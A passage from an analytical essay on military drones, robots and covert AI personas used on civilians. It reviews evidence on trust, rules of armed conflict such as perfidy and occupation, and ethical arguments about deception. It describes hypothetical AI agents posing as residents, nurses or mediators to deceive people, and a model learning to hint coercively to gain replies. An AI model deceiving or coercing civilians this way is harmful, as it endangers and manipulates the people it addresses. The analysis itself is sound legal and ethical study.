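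Other studies have sampled people far from any war. Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, had 316 people rate a security robot online. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked a representative sample of Americans about trust in military AI and about blaming drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians. Their answers may help predict what American voters will tolerate, but not how people living where the drones operate will react. None of these experiments sampled residents of a town controlled by a foreign army, who might respond differently to a humanlike robot with pepper spray.

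### Unarmed drones over Congo

The United Nations began flying unarmed surveillance drones over the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in December 2013. At the launch in Goma, the head of UN peacekeeping said the mission needed such tools to do its job, which included protecting civilians, according to UN News' *UN launches unmanned surveillance aircraft to better protect civilians* (2013). Andrews notes in *Drones in the DRC* (2017) that the UN's drones are much less widely known than those used in Pakistan, Iraq, Israel and Afghanistan.

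Dorn and Webb (2017), in *Eyes in the sky for peacekeeping*, explain that UN headquarters called the mission's aircraft Unarmed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and avoided the word "drones" because of its association with targeted killings in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen. But the Security Council had also authorised the mission to carry out offensive operations against armed groups, so residents had some reason to wonder how it would use the aircraft's images.

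In October 2014 one of the drones crashed and burned in farmland north of Goma. O'Grady (2015) found in *How a U.N. Drone Crashed in Congo and Was Promptly Forgotten* that UN officials had retrieved the valuable equipment, including the black box, radar and cameras, but left other parts behind. The engine and a tail arm with UN markings stayed in a resident's home for months. Debris lay in a field whose owner could no longer afford to farm. Residents saw what the UN had left behind but had no way to see the intelligence the drone had gathered.

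People can also blame unarmed drones for strikes by armed ones. The New Times' *Minister slams MONUSCO over mild condemnation of deadly Masisi drone attack* (2026) repeats accusations that the UN mission's intelligence guided government drone strikes on rebels and civilians. The New Times is a Rwandan newspaper, and UN experts say Rwanda backs the rebels, so the claim needs independent evidence. Even if it's false, it could damage trust, because people who see a drone can't tell who receives its pictures.

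These incidents don't show what most people in eastern Congo thought of the UN's drones.

### Armed drones and the orders they enforce

There is more research on armed drones. *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, draws on interviews with people from north-west Pakistan who described constant fear and said they avoided gatherings. Singer also found anger elsewhere in Pakistan, where a pop song accused Americans of fighting without honour. But Aqil Shah interviewed 167 well-informed adults from North Waziristan, the most heavily targeted area, for *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018) and found no evidence that strikes significantly increased militant recruitment.

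These findings can all be true, since people can fear and resent drones without joining an armed group. But a stabilization force needs residents to cooperate with it, not just to stay out of the insurgency.

It is also unclear how much of the anger is about the use of a drone rather than the strike itself. Singer doubts that critics would have been satisfied if a piloted F-16 had carried out the same attack. The Afghan survey experiment didn't compare weapons, so it can't settle this.

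Seven Israeli soldiers and officers told +972 Magazine that forces in Gaza had dropped grenades from small commercial drones to drive civilians from their homes or stop them from returning (*Like a video game*, 2025). Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, an advocacy group, reported in 2024 that residents of Nuseirat refugee camp had heard drones play recordings of crying babies and that the drones fired on people who went outside. These accounts are hard to check because Israel has kept foreign journalists from entering Gaza freely. Residents who believe them will have good reason to stay indoors if a drone later announces a safe route.

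### "Grandma, get on"

The most encouraging cases come from Ukraine, where the robots belong to the residents' own army. On 25 April 2026, soldiers near Lyman spotted a 77-year-old woman, Antonina Horuzha, walking along a road exposed to Russian fire. They sent a ground robot to collect her. Batiuk (2026) reports in *Ukrainian ground robot evacuates woman, 77, from grey zone* that they covered it with a blanket that read "Grandma, get on" to avoid frightening her. Horuzha later told the BBC that she had thought she wouldn't make it. Military Times reported in *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers* (2026) that three other civilians followed a drone to a pickup point, where an armoured vehicle met them.

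Robots don't always remove the risk to soldiers. *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that usually hauled ammunition but evacuated civilians wounded by a Russian drone. Soldiers walked the whole route to protect them.

Residents have helped the robots in return. In October 2026 a woman on a bicycle freed a stuck robot in the Sumy region, and another resident cleared a path for one during a combat mission. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026) reports that the local brigade thanked the woman but urged civilians to stay away from combat zones. An army that wins affection for its robots may therefore draw civilians towards machines that the enemy is trying to destroy.

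These residents probably helped because they already supported the army, and a foreign force couldn't count on the same response. The Ukrainian military and government also publicise the rescues that go well. Ukraine's ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October alone (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*), so we can't infer much about the usual encounter from a few videos.

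### Surrendering to a drone

Both sides in Ukraine also use drones to persuade enemy soldiers to surrender. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project uses them to guide Russians into captivity and has released an animated video explaining the steps, according to Noviny.sk's *Keď sa objaví dron, nemusí útočiť* (2026). A Russian platoon commander quoted by the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) said his side had dropped radios to Ukrainians who had laid down their weapons, so that Russian troops could direct them. According to Lenta.ru (2026), Russia's defence ministry says its drone operators have also combined leaflets with recorded appeals.

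None of these accounts shows how many soldiers surrendered because of a drone. A soldier who follows a drone to surrender is betting that its operator will guide him and not kill him, perhaps because every alternative looks worse. His choice is poor evidence that a family would trust a drone flying over its village.

### What a fair test would need

Nobody appears to have published a proper evaluation of a robot deployed to build a population's trust. An army could run one by randomly assigning either soldiers or equally polite robots to similar checkpoints. Researchers could then compare injuries, complaints and tips, and survey residents about the force using indirect questions. Without the soldiers for comparison, the army couldn't tell whether residents trusted the robots or just liked being treated politely.

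## What the law of armed conflict allows

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, contains no general rule against lying. It protects people's lives, health and dignity, but not the accuracy of what they read. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha (2023), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, explain in *Foghorns of war* that a party to a war may try to influence civilians and even urge them to oppose its enemy. An army that invents a resident to praise a new power station therefore usually breaks no rule, though it would break one if it gave that persona a red cross badge.

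The main treaties are the Hague Regulations of 1907, which cover fighting and occupation; the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect people such as prisoners and civilians in enemy hands; and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which adds detailed rules for wars between states. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding, applies even to states that never signed a treaty containing them.

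### Deceiving the enemy

Article 37(2) of the Protocol permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an adversary or make it act recklessly. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. *Disinformation and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Eifuku, 2024) quotes Germany's 1992 military manual, which allows "political and military propaganda by spreading even false information". According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*, the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, gives fake orders that appear to come from an enemy commander as an example of a lawful ruse.

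A ruse must not break any other rule of armed conflict. The law also permits ruses only to mislead an "adversary", a word that Katz (2021), in *Liar's war*, considers more narrowly military than "enemy". Deceiving civilians is lawful mainly because no general rule forbids it. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* relies on the Lotus principle, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The Lieber Institute's *Information Warfare and the Protection of Civilians in the Gaza Conflict* (2024) objects that past tolerance of deception doesn't authorise every future use, because the purpose of this law is to protect civilians. That objection is persuasive when a lie puts people in danger, but much less so when the lie concerns a minor matter such as bus service.

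Article 37(1) of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting enemies to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. The classic case is a soldier who raises a white flag and then shoots the men who come to accept his surrender.

Most covert personas are not perfidious, even though those that pose as local residents all pretend to be civilians, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists as an example of perfidy. When a woman reads that her supposed neighbour likes the new clinic, she isn't deciding whether to hold her fire, and nobody uses her trust to kill or capture an enemy.

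*Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* addresses deceptions that are neither lawful ruses nor prohibited perfidy. Suppose an AI agent poses online as a wounded soldier to get an enemy medic to reveal his unit's location. This deception invites trust in a legal protection, so it falls outside the Protocol's definition of a ruse. But Article 37(1) doesn't prohibit it if nobody is killed, injured or captured as a result.

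Articles 38 and 39 don't require any such result. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent, the flag of truce and other protective emblems, and unauthorised use of the United Nations emblem. Article 39 bans using the flags and uniforms of neutral states, and bans using the enemy's during attacks or to help military operations. In a fake video of an enemy general, the false orders may be a lawful ruse, but showing him in uniform could breach Article 39. The drafters had physical uniforms in mind, and it is unclear whether the ban covers a generated image of one.

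### When words put civilians in danger

Several of the strongest protections for civilians apply only to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence. As Eifuku explains, the Tallinn Manual therefore does not count psychological operations as attacks.

Eifuku, who works at the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, considers a party that lies to fleeing civilians so that they will walk into a minefield. The lie would count as an attack only if it caused the deaths almost as directly as physical violence would. Eifuku thinks it usually would not, unless any ordinary person would almost certainly have acted on the lie. But deliberately luring civilians into a minefield may still breach Article 51(1), which gives them general protection against dangers arising from military operations. Norway's military manual likewise treats information intended to mislead civilians and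 cause them injury as illegal psychological warfare.

AI agents might make the causal link easier to prove. Someone who drops a leaflet doesn't know who will read it or what they will do. An agent could talk with one family for an hour, learn that they have no car, and answer each of their doubts about a particular road. Its operator would also have a record of the conversation.

False rumours about food are another difficult case. If personas convince a besieged town that its relief flour is poisoned, in Eifuku's view they have not attacked the flour, because it is still edible. But if residents depend on that flour and can't test it, spreading the rumour may violate the ban on starving civilians in Article 54(1). Katz adds that wilfully impeding relief supplies through disinformation could be a war crime.

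Article 51(2) prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha give the example of hackers who send false air-raid alarms to keep a town in terror or drive people out. The words "primary purpose" make the rule hard to enforce, since an army can usually claim another purpose. They also allow honest warnings, which can be terrifying. Article 57(2)(c) requires armies to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

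Disinformation about aid workers can also be illegal. Article 71 of the Protocol protects them, and Article 70 requires the parties to let agreed relief operations through. An army may criticise an aid organisation for wasting money, but according to Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, it may not spread stories that it can expect to lead to violence against the organisation's staff.

Posting true material can still be illegal. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity", and Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha conclude that sharing prisoners' images, interrogations or private messages is often illegal. This makes the prisoner videos from Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project legally questionable even if the men volunteered, because Article 7 bars prisoners from giving up their rights under the Convention.

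### The manual in Nicaragua

The best-known judgment on psychological operations is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The court found that in 1983 a US government agency had supplied the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, with a manual called *Operaciones sicológicas en guerra de guerrillas* ("Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare").

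The manual discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians, but it said the contras might need to shoot civilians who tried to leave a town. It advised them to "neutralize" local judges and officials after something resembling a trial in front of residents, and to hire professional criminals for unspecified jobs. It also suggested provoking the authorities into violence at demonstrations to create "martyrs".

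The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including supplying the manual, but not for everything the contras did. Washington had financed, trained and equipped them, but to hold it responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. By 14 votes to one, the court found that the United States had encouraged the contras to commit acts contrary to general principles of humanitarian law. It did not need to decide whether any contra had committed such acts to reach this finding.

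An American reservation kept the court from applying multilateral treaties, so it relied on customary law and general principles. Judge Roberto Ago doubted that these sources matched the Geneva Conventions as closely as the court assumed. But because the court relied on them, the duty not to encourage violations also applies to states outside the Protocol. Costa Rica repeats the duty in its official position on cyber operations.

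The judgment did not condemn psychological operations in general. An AI agent that urged militia supporters to beat a suspected informer would come close to what the manual did, and the army that ran it could hardly defend itself by saying that no human wrote the message. The "effective control" test applies to separate groups such as the contras, but an army's software is its own equipment.

It is harder to establish what the army should have expected. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha stress that the court's finding concerned circumstances in which violations were "likely or foreseeable". If an agent had threatened people during testing, its operators would struggle to argue that later threats were unforeseeable.

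### Is a post a military operation?

Under Article 57(1), armies must take "constant care" to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations". Because this duty isn't limited to attacks, it could require an army to consider residents' safety before it launches any campaign that uses personas, though lawyers disagree about whether such a campaign is a military operation.

Both sides can cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which defines "military operations" broadly under Article 57 and narrowly under Article 48. Under Article 57, the term includes "any movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. *Principle of precautions*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, uses the same broad wording. Under Article 48, the commentary limits the term to operations that involve violence and excludes ideological, political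 or religious campaigns.

The *Tallinn Manual* describes leaflets and propaganda broadcasts as lawful even when they are aimed at civilians. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also treats propaganda as generally permissible, even when aimed at civilians, unless it incites violations of the law of war.

Scholars are less comfortable with the current law. Katz finds only a patchwork of protections with many gaps and ambiguities. In *Protecting the global information space in times of armed conflict*, Lahmann (2021) builds on a paper he wrote with Robin Geiss and asks whether the existing rules meet civilians' needs. He cites Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, and who explains that they may not because states wrote them for weapons and tactics that damage, destroy, injure or kill. Those were the effects civilians mostly needed protection from at the time.

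The broad reading is most convincing when messages support an operation that uses force, for example when personas tell residents which streets to avoid during a raid. It is less convincing for an account that praises the bus service in a town where fighting ended months ago. Eifuku's argument about the minefield works under either reading, because the mines are a danger arising from military operations even if the lie about them is not part of one.

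### Reporting a tank through an app

Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This exception matters for Ukrainians who use eVorog to report Russian troops.

ICRC guidance from 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction. The link between the act and the harm must be direct, and the act must be intended to help one side at the other's expense. Under the guidance, passing on tactical information for a specific attack counts as direct participation.

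A woman who sends the location of a parked tank to a drone crew that is ready to strike probably meets all three conditions. Her neighbour, who reports that more soldiers than usual are buying bread, probably doesn't, because there are too many steps between his report and any harm. Russian troops could lawfully attack the woman while she is taking part, but not the next day as punishment. If they occupy the town, they may arrest and try her, but the Fourth Geneva Convention requires a fair trial.

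A soldier who sees someone hold up a phone can't tell whether she is reporting his position or looking for a signal. Under the ICRC's guidance, if he is in doubt, he should presume that she is protected. He might not, so a reporting app can endanger people who have never used it. *Civilian hackers in war* (Rodenhäuser, 2026) examines the legal limits on another group of civilians who help armies from their phones and computers.

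Residents don't lose their protection from attack by believing an army's messages or leaving friendly comments under them. A civilian contractor who writes posts about new clinics also keeps that protection, but one who uses a persona to guide enemy fighters into an ambush probably loses it.

### Running an occupied town

An occupying army has more duties because it has power over the people it is trying to persuade. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires it to restore public order and civil life as far as possible and to respect existing laws unless it absolutely cannot. Telling residents about curfews, clinics and courts is part of that duty.

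Articles 44 and 45 of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbid an occupying power to force residents to give information about the other side's army or to swear allegiance. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also entitles residents to respect for their honour, family life, religion and customs, and Article 31 bans physical or moral coercion, particularly to obtain information.

These rules therefore allow a chatbot to ask residents for tips, as long as it doesn't pressure them. Hinting that a family's food ration depended on the answer would break Article 31. A language model trained to get as many replies as possible might learn to drop such hints without being told to.

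Article 51 of the Convention goes further. It prohibits an occupying power from compelling residents to serve in its armed or auxiliary forces, and from using "pressure or propaganda which aims at securing voluntary enlistment". A post in which an invented resident of Melitopol said that joining the Russian army had paid off his family's debts would violate this rule, even if a real family had said the same thing. Russia claims to have annexed the area, but under Article 47 annexation does not deprive residents of the Convention's protection.

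The ICRC updated its commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention in 2025 after five years of research and consultation, according to its *Protecting civilians in good faith*. The Public's *Protection of children under occupation* reports that, under the new commentary, an occupier has no right to "re-educate" children to adopt its identity or to subject them to a propaganda system. The commentary isn't binding, but courts and military lawyers take the ICRC's interpretations seriously. An occupier that aims its personas at teenagers therefore has a weaker legal case than one that aims them at adults.

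### Civil wars and states outside the Protocol

Many stabilization operations take place in civil wars. When foreign troops help a consenting government fight rebels, as American forces did for most of the war in Afghanistan, the law treats the conflict as non-international and the rules on occupation don't apply. Additional Protocol II, a short treaty, covers some civil wars, and customary law fills many of the gaps.

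| Rule | War between states | Civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Perfidy | Protocol I, Article 37 | Custom, though its application to capture is less certain |
| Protective emblems | Protocol I, Article 38 | Protocol II, Article 12, and custom |
| Terrorising civilians | Protocol I, Article 51(2) | Protocol II, Article 13(2), and custom |
| Direct participation | Protocol I, Article 51(3) | Protocol II, Article 13(3), and custom |
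| Constant care | Protocol I, Article 57(1) | Custom |
| Encouraging violations | Geneva Conventions and custom | Geneva Conventions and custom |
| Occupation | Hague Regulations and Fourth Geneva Convention | Not applicable |

The ban on perfidy in civil wars rests partly on a 1995 decision by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the judges cite a Nigerian Supreme Court ruling that rebels must not pose as civilians during military operations.

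Protocol I also has important gaps in its membership. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined it, but India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it either, so it did not apply as a treaty to their wars of 2025 and 2026. All of these states are parties to the Geneva Conventions and are bound by customary law, but they can dispute whether a particular article of the Protocol has become custom.

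### Human rights law

Human rights law still applies in wartime and protects some things that the law of armed conflict does not, including freedom of expression and democratic processes. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy in Article 17 and the right to hold opinions without interference in Article 19. A secret file on residents' politics and arrest records could violate their privacy even if the army never sent them a message.

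It is less clear whether hidden persuasion interferes with an opinion. Ordinary political arguments are also meant to change people's minds, so a court would probably look for something more, such as threats or the exploitation of a person's mental illness.

States also disagree about whether these duties apply to their troops abroad. The United States has long held that the Covenant applies only on its own territory. The International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights have applied human rights treaties to armies that control foreign territory.

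In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for violations in occupied Ukraine, including the indoctrination of schoolchildren. The court could consider only events up to 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Telegram comments that researchers collected from 2024 onwards are outside its jurisdiction.

Human rights law also covers influence operations unconnected to a war. The American posts against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines had no apparent connection to any fighting, so the law of armed conflict probably did not apply to them, however dangerous they were.

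### Checking an agent before using it

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Costa Rica considers this duty customary and therefore binding on every state, but not all states agree. A system of personas that helps troops win a battle might count as a method of warfare, while a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection almost certainly does not.

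A legal review would be sensible even where Article 36 doesn't require one. A military lawyer can read a leaflet before anyone prints it, but can't read an agent's messages in advance because the agent writes them during the conversation. The lawyer would instead have to test how the agent responds when a user asks whether it is a nurse, when a fighter asks whether he can surrender safely, and when a young man under occupation asks about joining the army. The tests would need repeating whenever somebody changed the model or its instructions, because either change could alter the answers.

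### Four invented people

The same software could run all four of these personas:

| Persona | Legal position | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| A resident who praises reconstruction | Usually lawful | No general ban on propaganda |
| A false Red Cross nurse | Unlawful | Protocol I, Article 38; First Geneva Convention |
| A source of false evacuation advice | Unlawful if it is meant to put civilians in danger; otherwise disputed | Protocol I, Articles 51 and 57 |
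| A negotiator who lures fighters to capture | Unlawful under Protocol I if it abuses a promise of legal protection | Protocol I, Article 37 |

An AI persona posing as a local resident can praise schools that don't exist without breaking the law of armed conflict. It would break that law if it encouraged people under occupation to enlist, or told them that contaminated water was safe to drink. An army that gave the persona a real resident's face could also violate that person's privacy and, under occupation, their right to respect for their honour.

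An army that uses an AI persona to pose as a Red Cross nurse breaks the law even if all the persona's medical advice is correct. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* explains that deliberately misusing the emblem to deceive an adversary is a violation in itself. States that haven't joined Protocol I are also bound, because Article 44 of the First Geneva Convention restricts the words "Red Cross" as well as the emblem. The Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed about subtler imitations, such as an email that appears to come from the ICRC's internet domain. If the persona found out where wounded fighters were hiding so that troops could capture them, the army would probably be committing perfidy as well.

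The legality of false evacuation advice depends on the operator's purpose and the likely consequences. An army that sends families down a mined road to get them killed probably breaches its duty to protect civilians, even if their deaths don't legally count as the result of an attack. If it sends them ahead of its own convoy so that the enemy won't shoot, it violates Article 51(7), which forbids moving civilians to shield military operations. The hardest case is a false report of a road closure that is meant to mislead enemy troops but also sends families on a dangerous detour. A court that took the broad view of "military operations" would ask whether the army had taken constant care to spare the families.

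The accounts that told Iranians to go to Evin Prison after the bombing come close to this persona. If Israel ran them, the Protocol's rules would apply only as far as they are customary, and a court would ask what the operators knew about the dangers at the site. The calls seem not to have drawn a crowd. Eifuku explains that some violations require actual harm, while for others the act alone is enough. A claim based on injuries would therefore probably fail, but one based on the duty to protect civilians might succeed.

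For the negotiator, whether capturing fighters at a meeting is lawful depends on why they trusted the persona. If they come to buy weapons from an invented smuggler, they have no reason to think the law protects them there, so arresting them is a lawful ruse. If they come because an invented mediator offers truce talks and guarantees their safety under the law, capturing them is perfidy under Article 37.

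The United States may not accept that conclusion. Its *Law of War Manual*, quoted in CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, suggests that feigning legal protection to capture enemies "may not be prohibited". The Case Matrix Network notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court criminalizes treacherous killing and wounding but not treacherous capture. In a war between states, a British unit that used the false mediator would violate Protocol I, which Britain has ratified. An American unit could argue that it had acted lawfully, unless it had misused a flag of truce, which the Hague Regulations forbid separately.

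## Whether deceiving civilians can be justified

The law usually lets an army invent a resident who praises a new power station, but the army may still wrong the people who believe the resident is real. *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations* (Skerker, 2023) opens with a similar case. Civilians are too afraid of insurgents to help the army, so a psychological operations team thousands of miles away writes social media messages against the insurgents that appear to come from local people. The messages might give a frightened resident the confidence to join in.

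### The argument for a fake neighbour

The best argument for such an operation compares the lie with other things that armies do in war:

1. An army with a just cause may sometimes use force that it expects to kill civilians, provided that it doesn't aim at them and the expected harm isn't excessive.
2. A false belief about who wrote a message usually harms a civilian much less than an air strike or a gun battle.
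3. In some towns, messages from invented neighbours would win enough cooperation to reduce the fighting.
4. Honest messages from the same army would not, because residents distrust it or never get to hear it.
5. If an army may cause a serious harm to achieve something, it may cause a lesser harm to achieve the same thing when no harmless method would work.

If all five are true, an army may sometimes use covert personas on civilians.

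The fourth premise has some historical support. Several communist governments blocked the Voice of America, an openly American broadcaster. In the 1960s the CIA tried disguised publications instead. Its LC-Cassock operation printed near-exact copies of East German magazines, complete with socialist propaganda, and added accurate news that the authorities wanted to hide. Skerker is inclined to excuse the false label because it helped undo an unjust deception, though he asks whether the CIA would have protected readers who protested about what they had learned.

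The third premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is poor. Persuasion trials show that AI can change opinions, but no published study shows that a covert persona has reduced violence in a war. If the premise is wrong, an army that relies on it will have deceived people without reducing violence.

The philosopher James Edwin Mahon rejects the fifth premise, though it sounds like common sense. He argues that deception is morally worse than coercion, other things being equal, and that permission to coerce people never includes permission to deceive them. Skerker suggests one reason to take this seriously, which is that people know when someone is robbing them, while deceived people believe they are pursuing their own interests even as they serve someone else's. Sissela Bok, author of the standard work *Lying* (1978), called deceit and violence "the two forms of deliberate assault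 on human beings" (quoted in Lee, *Bok*).

None of this shows that lying to civilians about who wrote a message is worse than bombing them, and most people would rather be fooled than killed. But the argument has another gap, because its first premise covers unintended deaths, whereas the people running a persona intend to deceive residents and their plan depends on residents believing them. Seumas Miller (2023) partly answers this in *Characterising cognitive warfare*, arguing that the rule against deliberately targeting civilians has much less force when the intended harm isn't death or serious injury. The deception might then be justified, but the army would have to justify it separately rather than rely on its right to use force.

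### Whom an army may deceive

Skerker's main objection is that deceiving most civilians wrongs them because they are not "liable" to deception. People can lose their claim to honest dealing by violating other people's rights, or give it up by joining a contest in which everyone expects tricks. In 1943 British intelligence planted false invasion plans on a corpse for German intelligence officers to find. Those officers practised deception themselves, so the trick did not wrong them. Most civilians, such as a baker in a contested town, have neither violated anyone's rights nor joined such a contest.

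Skerker wants officers to ask whether a message is deceptive or likely to stir up emotions such as hatred, whether its audience is morally liable to such treatment, whether its purpose is just, and whether its side effects are proportionate. Using a fake neighbour to influence a civilian, such as a baker, fails the liability test. That failure creates a strong presumption against the operation, with rare exceptions where the army could justify its reasons to the people it deceived.

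A resident who plants bombs has probably lost any right to honest dealing with the army, and an army might say the same of residents who hide bombers or cheer them on. But a public post also reaches residents who do none of these things. Miller adds that civilians who endorse their side's propaganda may be its victims, and that in practice nobody can tell these victims apart from people who know exactly what they are supporting.

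Miller would allow armies to deceive civilians in more cases than Skerker would. He thinks that outside war, a liberal democracy can usually rely on blocking hostile propaganda and spreading truthful counter-narratives, and should direct any deception at culpable people, such as members of the hostile state's security agencies. In a just war, he thinks deceiving innocent civilians might also be justified if it works, no less harmful method would be as effective, and the good achieved outweighs the harm. His example is convincing an enemy population that its forces can't win when in fact they can.

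That example concerns an enemy population during a war. A stabilization force works among people it says it is protecting, often after the worst fighting has ended. By then, the emergency that might have excused deception has eased, and honest messages have more time to work. Miller's argument therefore gives little support to personas that praise a new police force.

He also classes most covert political action as what philosophers call "dirty hands", a real wrong done for a greater good. Such an act may be justified overall and still wrong its victims. An army that accepts this defence should probably tell residents the truth once it is safe.

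### Safety in false numbers

Another objection is that personas manipulate people. Skerker's frightened resident reasons sensibly that speaking out is safer if most of her neighbours agree with her, but she is wrong about her neighbours. Robert Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. That fits her case better than the popular view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Noggle in 2026), that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Massimo Renzo likewise argues that manipulators use their targets' ability to reason for their own ends.

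Some philosophers think this makes manipulation sound worse than it is. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices and that much manipulation, such as that in courtship, is benign. Shlomo Cohen points to the small manipulations that ease awkward social situations. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right.

Even if they are all correct, the resident still has a right not to be led into danger by false information. She criticises the militia because 200 neighbours seem to have done so already, and she thinks it can't punish them all. If 190 of those neighbours are accounts run by software, she has joined only ten real people, and eleven people are few enough for a militia to find.

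The army could reply that her post will encourage others to speak until the false crowd becomes a real one. This might happen, but the first real people to speak take the greatest risk, without having agreed to it. Skerker has a similar worry about comic books that an American task force gave to children in the Philippines to discourage them from joining jihadist groups. He worries that a comic might inspire a teenager to stand up to a recruiter, and that there might be no one to protect him.

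Manipulation can also support a decision that someone has already made. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who has left an abusive partner is tempted to return, and a man manipulates her into staying away. He may have acted rightly on balance, although an honest method would have been better. A similar argument would defend using a persona to help a young man stick to his decision to leave a militia. But the man in the example knows what the woman decided, while an army that relies on social media posts is often guessing what someone has decided.

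### Trust, consent and legitimacy

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that deception is the real threat to trust and that people need the means to place their trust well. More trust is therefore not always better, though armies often talk as if it were. A stranger who gives bad directions by mistake damages trust much less than one who misleads on purpose. To judge a claim, people need to know who is making it and have some way to check it. Repeating a claim doesn't make it more credible, just as buying extra copies of a newspaper doesn't make its stories more credible. Fifty personas run by one office likewise add no credibility to a claim by repeating it, but readers can't tell that they share a source.

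In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says she wants more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy. By that standard, a campaign that persuades residents to trust a corrupt police force has harmed them, even if every survey shows that trust has risen.

Bok's objection is about fairness. Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* that everybody benefits from living among people who mostly tell the truth. Liars are free riders because they depend on others to keep up a practice that they exempt themselves from. A fake neighbour is believable only because real neighbours tend to be honest about which roads are safe. Even if an army owes no fair play to a militia that lies constantly, it is deceiving the residents, who keep the practice going.

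Deception also affects whether a government is legitimate. O'Neill argues that informed consent matters because it shows that a transaction didn't rest on deception or coercion. Liberal states justify their power by the consent of the governed, and Skerker argues that citizens can't consent to what their government does if it isn't candid with them. If a town accepts a new police force because invented neighbours seemed to accept it, the streets may be quieter, but the residents have not given meaningful consent. The deception therefore undermines the official American goal of stabilization, which is legitimate local authority.

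One reply is that few governments began with informed consent, and people can't debate freely while a militia is shooting at them. This may justify emergency rule for a while, but it doesn't make acquiescence the same as consent.

A better reply is that residents will eventually judge the police by experience. If officers answer calls and don't take bribes, people will have good reasons to support them, and the early deception may stop mattering. In that case, though, the officers' conduct has made them legitimate, and the personas have at most given them time to prove themselves. The army could also mistake residents' use of the police for trust. A town usually has only one police force to call, and O'Neill warns that people's behaviour is poor evidence of trust when they have no alternative.

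Skerker's point about candour concerns a government and its own citizens, so it applies less directly to a foreign army. In his account of public speech, Miller argues that citizens have a right to address their political community as members of it, while foreigners have no such right and the community may decide whether to listen to them. A foreign army that poses as a local resident claims membership it doesn't have and takes that choice away from the community. Miller expects elected representatives to make the choice. Many contested towns have none, but individual residents can still decide whether to listen if they know that a foreign army is speaking.

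### When rivals do it first

Many officials would respond by pointing to Russia and China. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that both countries run large AI-enabled influence campaigns and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses".

Marcellino's point is plausible as a claim about speed and volume, since a few press officers can't answer thousands of bots by hand. But an army can respond at scale without pretending to be anyone else, by using AI to detect coordinated accounts, translate corrections into local dialects and publish them under its own name. The point supports using AI, but it doesn't show that the AI must pose as a neighbour.

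Yayboke, who works for an AI company, goes further and writes that the United States "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who won't restrain their own AI-driven operations. He also wants the United States to reduce the risk to civilians, keep people in control at several points, and never use AI content to encourage or excuse harm to civilians.

Under Miller's principle of reciprocity, whether an army may play unfairly depends on what the target has done. The principle would probably allow an army to feed false information to the officers who run a bot network. It can't justify deceiving a woman in Melitopol who reads the bots' comments, because she hasn't deceived anyone. If the other side responds with bots of its own, both armies will be lying to her.

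Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to describing such systems as a defence. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", because a military could use the technology exactly as its adversaries do. US Special Operations Command's wish list supports her objection, since it includes suppressing dissenting arguments, which is hardly a defensive use. Her point doesn't prove that every use is equally wrong, just as the same point about rifles wouldn't. But we learn little from calling a system defensive until the military says what the system may do and to whom.

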